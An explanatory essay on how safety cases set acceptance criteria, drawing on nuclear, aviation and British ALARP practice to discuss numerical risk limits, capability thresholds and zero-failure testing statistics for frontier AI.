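# Acceptance criteria in safety cases for AI systems: single risk metrics and multi-part tests

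## What a safety case must show before a system is accepted

In a safety case, the developer or operator of a system sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that it is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways write safety cases, as do suppliers of military equipment. A regulator or another authority reads the case before deciding whether the system may go into service. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry was the first to adopt the practice, in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other British industries followed after their own disasters, including oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people.

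The move to safety cases was partly a change in how regulators work. Previously, regulators wrote design rules and checked that companies followed them. With safety cases, the regulator sets a goal, and the developer chooses how to reach it and must then show that the result is good enough. This suits industries that change faster than anyone can rewrite the rules, which is a large part of the appeal for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). It also requires someone to decide what "good enough" means. The acceptance criterion is the condition, fixed in advance, that a safety case must meet before the decision-maker approves the system.

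### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a statement about an outcome, such as "this model will not cause a mass-casualty event". The evidence is a set of observable facts, such as test results. The argument is the developer's explanation of why the evidence, if sound, is enough to establish the claim.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch an example safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The claim is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, and the developer breaks this down into subclaims, each stating that the model lacks one dangerous capability. The evidence includes capability tests, a report from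 outside testers who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and expert opinion on the level at which capabilities become dangerous. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, after which the developer must prepare a new one. Buhl and colleagues offer the example as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

It is easy to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the safety claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published AI template for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Failed hacking attempts alone do not establish that claim. Someone also has to explain why the tests covered the attacks that matter, and why the testers got the model to perform as well as a determined attacker would.

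The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a decision-maker (a board, senior management or a regulator) accepts or refuses it. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. The reviewer should start by assuming that the system is unsafe and look for reasons to keep believing so. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of the process. In their method, reviewers attach written doubts to any step of the argument, and the developer must either refute each doubt or openly accept it as residual risk, which is the risk that remains with all safeguards in place. For British nuclear sites, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the licensee to name the qualified people responsible for each safety document and to scale independent review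 to the document's importance for safety.

Regulators usually set the acceptance criterion. When a developer chooses its own, Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to assess that choice as well as the argument, because even a flawless argument that a system meets a weak criterion establishes very little.

Feakins and colleagues object that writers of AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment and in effect argue that a model is safe because nobody found a problem in testing. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that a bird-strike test is only one step in showing this.

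Safety cases are widely used, but it is uncertain whether they make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 showed how preparing a safety case can become mere paperwork. British nuclear guidance is also under revision. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) responds to a government-commissioned taskforce that wanted simpler cases.

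### Metric, limit, criterion, evidence

Arguments about whether a system is "safe enough" often run together four different things.

In safety engineering, risk is the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A *risk metric* is a quantity that expresses risk, such as deaths per year, or core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage a reactor's core. A metric doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so a *limit* sets a value that the system must stay below. The *acceptance criterion* is the full rule for deciding whether to accept the system, which may be the limit alone or the limit plus other conditions. The *evidence* is whatever the developer offers to show that the system meets the criterion.

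The gap between the risk limit and the evidence for meeting it causes the most trouble in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a case should establish how safe the system is and, separately, how confident anyone can be in that assessment. For example, a case might claim fewer than one failure per billion hours with 95% confidence, which means that the assessors expect to be wrong one time in twenty. A developer can therefore fail to meet a criterion because the system is dangerous or because there is too little data to show that a safe system is safe, and the decision-maker may not be able to tell which. If the criterion sets a limit but no required level of confidence, a reviewer can end up accepting a best guess.

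Separating the four also shows what kind of disagreement people are having. Whether a valve fails once in a thousand uses is a technical matter, but how many deaths a society should tolerate from a technology is, as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, a social and political issue. It depends on who bears the risk and who benefits.

### Single-metric and multi-part tests

A system passes a single-metric test if one risk metric stays below a limit. To pass a multi-part test, it must meet several conditions, typically low risk, sufficient safety margin and defence in depth.

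A system can pass a single-metric test and fail a multi-part one. In an invented example, a pressure vessel is allowed to explode at most once in 100,000 years. Dangerous pressure surges come once in ten years, and its single relief valve fails to open in one surge out of 100,000. The vessel would therefore explode once in a million years, which passes the single-metric test by a factor of ten. It fails a multi-part test that also requires it to survive any single failure, because one stuck valve is enough to destroy it during a surge. The difference matters if the valve data are wrong. If the valve actually fails once in 1,000 surges, the vessel would explode once in 10,000 years, ten times more often than the limit allows, and there is no second safeguard to prevent it.

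*Safety margin* is the distance between the conditions engineers expect a system to face and the point at which it fails, kept to allow for error. A vessel that runs at 50 bar and bursts at 150 has a margin of 100 bar. Nuclear engineers pick severe events, such as the largest credible tsunami, and check under pessimistic assumptions that the plant survives them. ONR describes this as an approach in which analysts do not quantify risk and inspectors judge the design against fixed rules. It is attractive where nobody trusts the probabilities, but it still requires someone to judge which events are credible.

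*Defence in depth* means using successive protective layers so that no single failure leads to severe harm. Civil aircraft, for example, must be designed so that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software as an egregious lapse, because the developers had not dealt with faults in a single sensor.

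Several layers or components can fail from one shared cause, which is called *common-cause failure*, so counting layers is not enough. Suppose the vessel has two relief valves, each of which fails in one surge out of 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million surges. If a tenth of each valve's failures come from corrosion that jams both at once, they fail together about once in 10,000 surges, a hundred times as often. Building the second component differently from the first helps, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers still cannot assume independence and that the size of the benefit is very hard to measure.

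The usual way to estimate the risk of a complicated plant is *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), in which analysts list accident sequences and estimate the frequency and consequences of each. They use two kinds of diagram:

- An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Every path ends in an outcome. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that path.
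- A fault tree runs the other way, from one unwanted event (a pump fails to start) back through the combinations of causes that could produce it. Analysts continue until they reach basic failures for which they have data, and then calculate the probability of the event at the top.

The fault trees supply the probabilities at the branches of the event tree. Adding up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency (CDF). This total covers only the sequences that analysts thought to list, and the uncertainty about those they missed is called completeness uncertainty. Researchers have started to adapt these techniques to AI, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still describes risk modelling for frontier AI as nascent compared with that of other safety-critical sectors.

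### As low as reasonably practicable

A British operator who has met a limit may still have to reduce risk further, because employers must also reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the phrase regulators use for a duty in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and is excused from acting only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending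 the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis because a company must adopt a measure even if the costs exceed the benefits, unless they *grossly* exceed them. HSE has no formula for how large the excess must be, but the greater the risk, the larger it must be before a company can decline a measure. The company's ability to pay does not count. Inspectors usually skip this calculation and compare the company's measures with recognised good practice. A new technology may have no such practice, in which case the company must argue from first principles. HSE can reject a safety case if the design omits reasonably practicable improvements, and it cannot accept a less protected option on the grounds that it is significantly cheaper.

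Regulators commonly divide risk into three bands: unacceptable at the top, acceptable without further work at the bottom, and a middle band where the duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) determines how much more the operator must do. ALARP does not mean zero risk, and it does not replace a limit, because a risk can be ALARP and still be too high if every remaining safeguard is prohibitively expensive. Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, the applicant for a launch licence demonstrates ALARP in its safety case, and the regulator must also determine whether the residual risk is acceptable.

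Feakins and colleagues would apply ALARP to frontier AI, partly because ordinary risk calculations break down when a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, whose severity looks infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem by letting a developer deploy once the cost of reducing the risk further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It is not clear that this works, because if the harm counts as infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing its probability, and the duty to keep spending never ends. Applying ALARP still requires the judgement missing from the ordinary calculation, which is either a finite value for the catastrophe or a tolerable probability of it.

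### Why a capability threshold is not an acceptance criterion

Frontier AI developers mostly base their decisions on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give a non-expert significant help in developing a known biological weapon.

Developers can test what a model is able to do before they release it, but the probability that someone will use it to kill a thousand people is much harder to estimate. That probability depends on who the attackers are, what other tools they have and how well the defences outside the company work, and the worst outcomes have little or no accident record to learn from. Buhl and colleagues accept thresholds as a stand-in for risk in early safety cases, and expect criteria to move towards direct measures of risk as methods improve.

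Ziosi and colleagues find that some developers withhold a model or stop development when it reaches a capability threshold, while others add further safeguards at each level of capability. These thresholds do not specify how much risk may remain after the developer acts. Suppose two companies' models cross the same biological-weapons threshold. One company adds a filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests, and the other adds a filter that stops 99.9%. Both have added safeguards, but the first filter lets through a hundred times as large a share of dangerous requests as the second. To judge whether either model is acceptable, a decision-maker needs a separate standard for the safeguards or for the residual risk.

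A developer whose safety case rests on the model being below every threshold still has to justify where the thresholds are set. Buhl and colleagues require the case to include an argument that systems below them are safe enough to deploy in the chosen way. That argument can go out of date even if the model's measured capability stays the same, because the risk rises if more attackers become interested in a weapon or the defences against it weaken.

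## Setting a numerical limit on risk

Older industries usually state acceptable risk as a number, such as one severe accident per 10,000 reactor-years. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reviewed such limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping, spaceflight and the transport of hazardous materials, and found no good general guidance on how to set one. A regulator has to decide what to count before choosing a number.

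### What the number counts

Most limits count deaths, which are comparatively easy to measure, but a death count can miss most of the damage. In *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan*, Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026) point out that radiation from the 2011 Fukushima accident did limited direct harm, while contamination and the long relocation of residents did devastating economic and social harm. They want Japan's safety goals to limit large releases of radioactive material as well. Japan's regulator already has an interim limit of this kind, 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137.

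A limit can also apply to an event that comes before the harm, such as a terrorist group obtaining a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues note that the probability of such an event is usually easier to estimate than the probability of the deaths it leads to. But it is harder to decide how often the event could acceptably occur.

The right limit also depends on how many kinds of accident it covers. American launch regulators once set separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, each 30 in a million. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total allowed rose only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, but an operator whose rocket poses almost no toxic risk can now run more risk from debris.

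The limit also needs a unit. Aviation counts accidents per flight hour, and nuclear power counts them per reactor-year. A limit per hour lets the number of accidents grow with traffic. At one accident per 10 million flight hours, a fleet averages one accident a year if it flies 10 million hours a year and five if it flies 50 million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would fit the business cycle, but they warn that it would miss an attack with a biological weapon, which a group may need several years to develop.

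Regulators also distinguish individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies, from societal risk, the chance that a single event kills many people. An individual limit of one in a million per year is common. For a chemical works with 1,000 neighbours, this limit allows one death per 1,000 years. For an AI service that puts all 8 billion people at risk, it allows 8,000 deaths a year. An individual limit is therefore not much use on its own for a technology supplied worldwide.

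A limit can apply to total risk or to marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to a stated baseline. Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They want the increase expressed in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The choice of baseline is less clear. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers variously compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models.

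When the baseline moves with each new model, risk can rise a lot even though every model passes the test. If each model may add 10% to the risk from the one before, the risk is 2.6 times as high after ten models. European transport regulation avoids this by requiring that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. Another problem, raised by Koessler and colleagues, is that if companies may count their rivals' expected models in the baseline, each company can justify its own recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

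Because risk estimates are uncertain, the rule also has to specify which point in the range of estimates must fall below the limit. Suppose analysts' median estimate of an accident's frequency is 1 in a million per year, with a 5% chance that the true frequency is at least 10 in a million (the 95th percentile). If their uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the mean is 2.7 in a million. The estimate then meets a limit of 5 in a million per year if the rule uses the mean, but not if it uses the 95th percentile.

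The percentile is usually the stricter choice, but the mean becomes stricter when the uncertainty is very large. If the 95th percentile is 1,000 times the middle estimate, the mean is almost 7,000 times the middle estimate, because a few very high possible values dominate the average. The mean can therefore be the harder test to pass when expert estimates of a risk span several orders of magnitude.

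### The nuclear limits: from everyday risk to core damage

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two safety goals. For people near a plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of sudden death from other accidents. For the local population, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

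Designers needed quantities closer to the machinery than deaths among the neighbours. NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure for Future Plant Licensing* (2007) shows how to get from the goals to limits on two kinds of accident. The calculation for early deaths, which follow soon after a large dose of radiation, runs as follows:

1. Other accidents kill about 1 in 2,000 Americans per year. A share of 0.1% is 1 in 2 million per year, which applies to people within a mile of the site boundary.
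2. In the worst case, a large amount of radioactive material escapes through a big opening in the containment building before anyone has evacuated. A risk assessment of one plant, Surry, put the chance of such a release killing a given person within a mile at up to 3%.
3. Dividing 1 in 2 million by 3% gives 1 in 60,000. NRC rounds this down to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the limit on large early release frequency (LERF).

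The limit on core damage frequency (CDF) comes from the goal for cancer:

1. Cancer kills about 1 in 500 Americans per year. A share of 0.1% is 1 in 500,000, averaged over people within ten miles.
2. The calculation assumes that the containment is open, so that every core-damage accident leads to a large release. The Surry assessment put the resulting chance of a fatal cancer at up to 0.4% for a person within ten miles.
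3. Dividing 1 in 500,000 by 0.4% gives 1 in 2,000. NRC rounds this down to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

The rounding alone makes the core-damage limit five times stricter. CDF and LERF can be used in place of deaths only because researchers had already studied severe accidents in this type of reactor extensively and could provide the 3% and 0.4% figures.

*Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) reworks both calculations and finds them very cautious in places. The 0.4% comes from an accident that accounts for only 0.2% of Surry's estimated cancer risk. Both conversion factors come from a single plant, and data from another plant would probably give different limits.

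The death rates used to calculate the limit also change. Accidents killed 1 in 2,000 Americans in 2016 and about 1 in 1,500 in 2022, and drug overdoses caused most of the increase. If overdoses count as accidents, a rise in overdose deaths increases the risk a reactor is allowed to impose on its neighbours. White doubts that overdoses belong among accidents to which people are "generally exposed".

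The cancer death rate, by contrast, fell from 2 per 1,000 people in 1999 to 1.4 in 2022. White defends the older, higher rate as a conservative bound for every part of the population, but this seems backwards, because a higher rate permits more risk from the reactor. Among Asian and Pacific Islander Americans, the rate was about 0.9 per 1,000 in 2022. For them, a limit based on 2 per 1,000 allows more than twice the goal's 0.1%.

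The 0.1% figure is a policy choice rather than the result of a calculation. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) describes the numerical objectives as a prudent margin above the legal minimum of adequate protection. The Commission uses them to inform decisions, and it rejected a March 2023 staff draft that would have made the two health goals a licensing requirement.

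### The aviation limit: an accident rate divided by 100

The best-known limit in aviation is one in a billion per flight hour, for a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The training company Sassofia (2024) explains where it came from. Aircraft systems caused about 10% of serious accidents, or about one per 10 million flight hours, which implies about one per million hours from all causes. It seemed reasonable to require that systems in new designs cause serious accidents no more than about once per 10 million flight hours.

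Engineers can't tell whether an aircraft meets that target until they have analysed all its systems together. To set a target for each failure condition, regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic ones, a number that Sassofia calls arbitrary. Dividing one in 10 million by 100 gives a target of one in a billion for each.

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, and the risk for the whole aircraft depends on how many there are. An aircraft with 300 conditions, each at the limit, would have three such accidents per 10 million hours, three times the original target. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the same division by 100 for a typical large aircraft, and reports that the European regulator plans to apply the resulting limit to electric vertical take-off aircraft carrying passengers over cities. The count of 100 may not suit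 these aircraft, which are very different from large ones.

The two derivations also start from different judgements about what people should tolerate. The nuclear goals allow a small fraction of the risks people already run, while the aviation limit allows the systems of new aircraft to be as dangerous as those of older aircraft were.

### The British limits: what people already accept

British regulators use two numbers to separate their three bands of risk. Koessler and colleagues report that, for nuclear plants, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. HSE is among several regulators that use 1 in a million per year as an individual limit.

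HSE based its numbers on the risks that people accept in common activities such as driving. This comparison gives a sense of scale, but drivers choose to drive and benefit from the journey, while people living beside a reactor may not have chosen the risk and may gain little from it. In 1983, NRC instead compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way of generating electricity.

Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances makes such an accident unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels sets the threshold at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. The activities differ, but that seems unlikely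 to explain so large a gap. A company seeking a lenient limit for AI could therefore easily find a precedent.

Few regulators have worked out a risk limit from costs and benefits. Maritime regulators did so by using aviation to estimate how much benefit society expects in return for the risk of one death. They measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue leaves out benefits such as basic scientific advances.

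### Frequency-consequence curves

A single limit on expected deaths does not distinguish between many small accidents and one huge accident. Suppose one plant kills one person every ten years, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing 1,000 people. Each causes 0.1 expected deaths a year, so someone who gives every death equal weight has no reason to prefer either plant.

Most people would worry more about the second plant, and they would have reasonable grounds. An accident that kills 1,000 people at once can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community in a way that the same number of scattered deaths does not. The estimate of its risk is also less trustworthy. Ten years of operation will show whether the first plant kills roughly as many people as its owner predicted, but the second could run for a century without revealing that its true risk is ten times higher than predicted.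 However, extra spending to prevent large accidents may save fewer lives than the same money spent preventing small ones.

Regulators who want to treat large accidents separately use a frequency-consequence curve. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents kill N people or more. Both axes are usually logarithmic. The regulator draws a limit line that slopes downwards, and a system passes if its entire curve stays below the line.

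The slope of the line expresses how much the regulator dislikes large accidents. For example, a line might allow accidents with ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years. If the allowed frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the line allows accidents with 1,000 or more deaths once in 100,000 years. If it falls with the square of the number of deaths, the line allows them once in 10 million years, a limit 100 times stricter. Regulators cannot choose between these slopes on engineering grounds alone.

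The limit can apply to consequences other than deaths. The curve in NRC's 2007 study limits the radiation dose at each accident frequency, allowing only very small doses from frequent accidents and larger doses from rarer ones. In the study's worked example, analysts keep any accident sequence whose 95th-percentile frequency is at least 1 in 10 million per year, so that a sequence isn't dropped from the analysis merely because the best estimate of its frequency is low.

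### Proposed limits for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains how to choose a limit for AI but does not recommend a number. Its figures are illustrations, such as a company accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon. The example safety case by Buhl and colleagues sets a limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills 1,000 or more people. This would fall inside the range that regulators use for other industries, ten times stricter than the most lenient limit and 10,000 times looser than the strictest.

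Koessler and colleagues make several arguments for a numerical limit. A limit on harm targets what the public cares about, whereas a capability threshold may rest on an ability that turns out to be harmless. Limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, let a company hold cyber risk and biological risk to the same standard. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to estimate its risk first and then decide that the estimate is acceptable.

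Koessler and colleagues' main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, partly because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on attackers. AI also has so many uses that a regulator would have to decide which effects a developer should answer for. They suggest that a limit might cover harm to users and harm by malicious actors, but not harm to workers whom AI displaces.

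A binding numerical limit also rewards low estimates. Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem in Japan, where operators already report core damage frequencies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would give them no reason to improve, and a limit of 1 in a million might lead them, consciously or not, to adjust the analysis until the plant passed. Zheng and colleagues propose that the regulator set a fixed upper limit on the risk to health, and that each operator be required to set a second target below its own current estimate and revise it every ten years. Operators would still be tempted to adjust the analysis under the second target, because they supply the estimates, and Zheng and colleagues concede that Japan's regulator does not rigorously verify them.

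For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or make their own. A company could also have a different assessor judge each stage of a biological attack, from idea to release, so that no single assessor determines the overall risk estimate.

Most of these objections concern the risk estimate and don't undermine the case for a limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which a risk limit informs decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, for instance, the company might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run further tests. Companies would mainly use the limit to help set capability thresholds. A company would choose a limit, work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.

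A capability threshold would then stand in for deaths, which are hard to estimate directly, as core damage frequency does for reactors. AI has no equivalent of the 3% and the 0.4%, because no body of accident research yet connects a score on a biology test to a number of deaths.

Later work has refined the method for setting a limit more than the limit itself. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends starting with a small number of risk scenarios and making limits specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. Ziosi and colleagues point to other work from 2025 on quantitative risk tiers and on limits informed by public panels. As of 2026, they still list tying acceptance criteria for frontier AI to actual harms as an open problem.

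### Sharing a limit among developers

A risk limit for a whole industry doesn't specify how much risk any one company may create. In a hypothetical example, a government limits the probability of AI causing an event that kills 50 or more people to 1 in 5,000 per year, a figure borrowed from a rule for a single industrial site. Five developers have four models each, and analysts have identified five pathways that could lead to such an event, including a biological attack and the sabotage of a power grid. The government divides the limit equally among the developers, then among each developer's models, and then among the pathways for each model.

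| Level | Limit per year | What the step depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 1 in 5,000 | A value judgement about how much risk of mass death to tolerate |
| Each of 5 developers | 1 in 25,000 | A value judgement about fair shares |
| Each of 4 models | 1 in 100,000 | A policy choice about how a developer may use its share |
| Each of 5 pathways | 1 in 500,000, or 2 in a million | A technical judgement about which pathways exist, and a convenient equal split |

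A reviewer can now work out how much the safeguards must reduce the risk. If a model without safeguards would have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a biological attack of this size, the developer has to cut that risk by a factor of 50. A filter that stops 98% of attacks would be just enough, provided the attackers it stops do not find a way around it.

The division by 100 resembles the one in aviation and has the same weakness. If analysts have missed a sixth pathway, the total leaves out its risk. Dependence between the pathways is less of a problem for the total, because the chance that at least one event happens can never exceed the sum of their probabilities, even if the events share a cause. Dependence can still make each estimate wrong.

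Dividing the limit equally among models is simple, but it gives a model with a billion users the same allowance as one with a thousand. The government could divide the limit by usage instead, which would favour the largest companies. If a sixth developer arrives with four models and receives the same allowance as the others, the total permitted risk rises to 1.2 in 5,000. If the total stays fixed, the existing developers must make their models safer because a competitor has arrived. Both options are mathematically consistent, so the government has to choose between them on grounds of fairness and competition policy.

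Responsibility is also hard to divide when models are interchangeable. Koessler and colleagues suggest using the legal test of whether the harm would have occurred but for the model. If an attacker could have used either of two companies' models, each company can argue that the attack would have happened anyway, and neither counts the harm against its share. The government would need a rule that assigns the harm to someone.

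The decision to borrow the limit from industrial sites is the largest value judgement. The rule allows each site its own risk of 1 in 5,000 per year, so the national total is higher. By applying that figure to the whole AI industry, the government in the example has treated five companies as a single site. If it had treated each developer as a site, the industry's total would be 1 in 1,000 per year. If it had treated each model as a site, the total would be 1 in 250. AI also differs from an industrial site in its benefits and in the people it puts at risk, many of whom live in countries that had no say in the limit.

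The number of people who live within reach of an industrial site also limits how many its worst accident can kill. When that number is low, a limit on events that kill "50 or more" can work without an upper bound. For AI, the same limit would cover both an attack that kills 50 people and a pandemic that kills 50 million, and would allow each at 1 in 5,000 per year. A government that used this figure for AI would have to add stricter limits for larger events, which means choosing the slope of a frequency-consequence curve.

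## The data needed to show that a risk limit is met

After a regulator sets a risk limit, a developer has to show that its system stays below the limit. The most direct evidence is a record of tests or operation. For rare disasters, the best possible record contains no failures, but even that record is consistent with a wide range of failure rates. A short calculation gives the upper end of that range.

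### What a test without failures establishes

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials, each with the same probability p of failure.

1. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all n succeed with probability (1 − p)^n.
2. For 95% confidence, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke: (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
3. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

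If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a test of n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Completing 3,000 trials without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence, or 4.7 for 95% confidence when one failure occurs.

Showing that an aircraft meets the aviation limit of one failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 300 years.

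The test can also reject systems that meet the limit. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, which requires no failures. A system with a third of the permitted risk passes 37% of the time, and one with a tenth passes 74% of the time. The only statistical way to reject fewer acceptable systems is to run a longer test that allows a few failures.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

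Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that limit, software fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which is over a million years of running one copy, or 114 years of running 10,000 copies at once.

Engineers had hoped to shorten the test by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the twenty-third bug would take about 340,000 years. Running several separately written programs and taking a vote on their outputs would help only if the programs rarely failed together, and Butler and Finelli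 argue that no feasible amount of testing can establish this. They conclude that society must either relax the requirement or give up on proving by experiment that it is met, though they dislike both options.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and watches a program run for some period without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail before it has run for the same period again. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without failure must therefore first watch the program run for a billion hours without failing. A shorter test is enough only if the observer already had strong reasons to trust the program.

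They also explain why fixing bugs brings diminishing returns. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it removes less risk. In their data from a command-and-control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A developer who patches each successful attack on an AI model would probably see a similar pattern.

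Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that just meets the one-in-a-billion requirement has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many such systems, so a much looser requirement would be hard to defend. A program may well meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, but nobody will know until it has been in service for a very long time.

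Aviation authorities certify software based on how carefully its developers worked, without requiring a measured failure probability. British nuclear guidance of the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needed other protection as well. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) add in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that an authority could set a less stringent requirement for a system's early years. This would be an open political decision about acceptable risk, and the authority would not have to overstate the technical evidence.

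The 2011 paper also explains that Littlewood and Strigini had set no fixed limit on how reliable software can be shown to be, because the feasible claim depends on the system and the available evidence. Many people had cited the original paper as proof of such a limit, for example one failure in 10,000 demands. Cheaper computers had already made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubts had then moved to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that marks each result as a success or failure is correct. The same shift matters for AI, because testers can send a model far more prompts than anyone could fly test flights.

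### Adding prior confidence to the test results

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with the test results, but the usual method requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can justify a particular prior, and if the test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the one the analyst chose.

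*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars. The assessor only has to state how confident they are that the system meets a design goal, and the lowest failure rate that is physically plausible. Many prior distributions fit those two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

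For a test without failures, the result is simple. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the goal g, and let L be the limit the developer wants to claim, which is higher than g. After n trials without failure, the assessor can be confident that the rate is below L with a probability of at least

θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n].

The formula assigns all the doubt, 1 − θ, to a failure rate just above L. This is the least favourable assumption, because a system that failed much more often would probably have failed during the test.

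Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 and the design goal is 1 in 100,000. The number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence then depends on where the assessor starts:

| Prior confidence that the system meets the goal | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 5,200 |
| 50% | about 3,000 |
| 80% | about 1,600 |
| 90% | about 750 |
| 95% | none |

The zero-failure bound requires 3,000 trials regardless of prior beliefs. Good prior evidence can cut the test to a quarter of that, roughly the same reduction as in the car example of Zhao and colleagues. Weak prior evidence makes the test longer. The last row shows the danger: an assessor who is already 95% confident needs no test at all, so the whole case depends on the reasons for that confidence.

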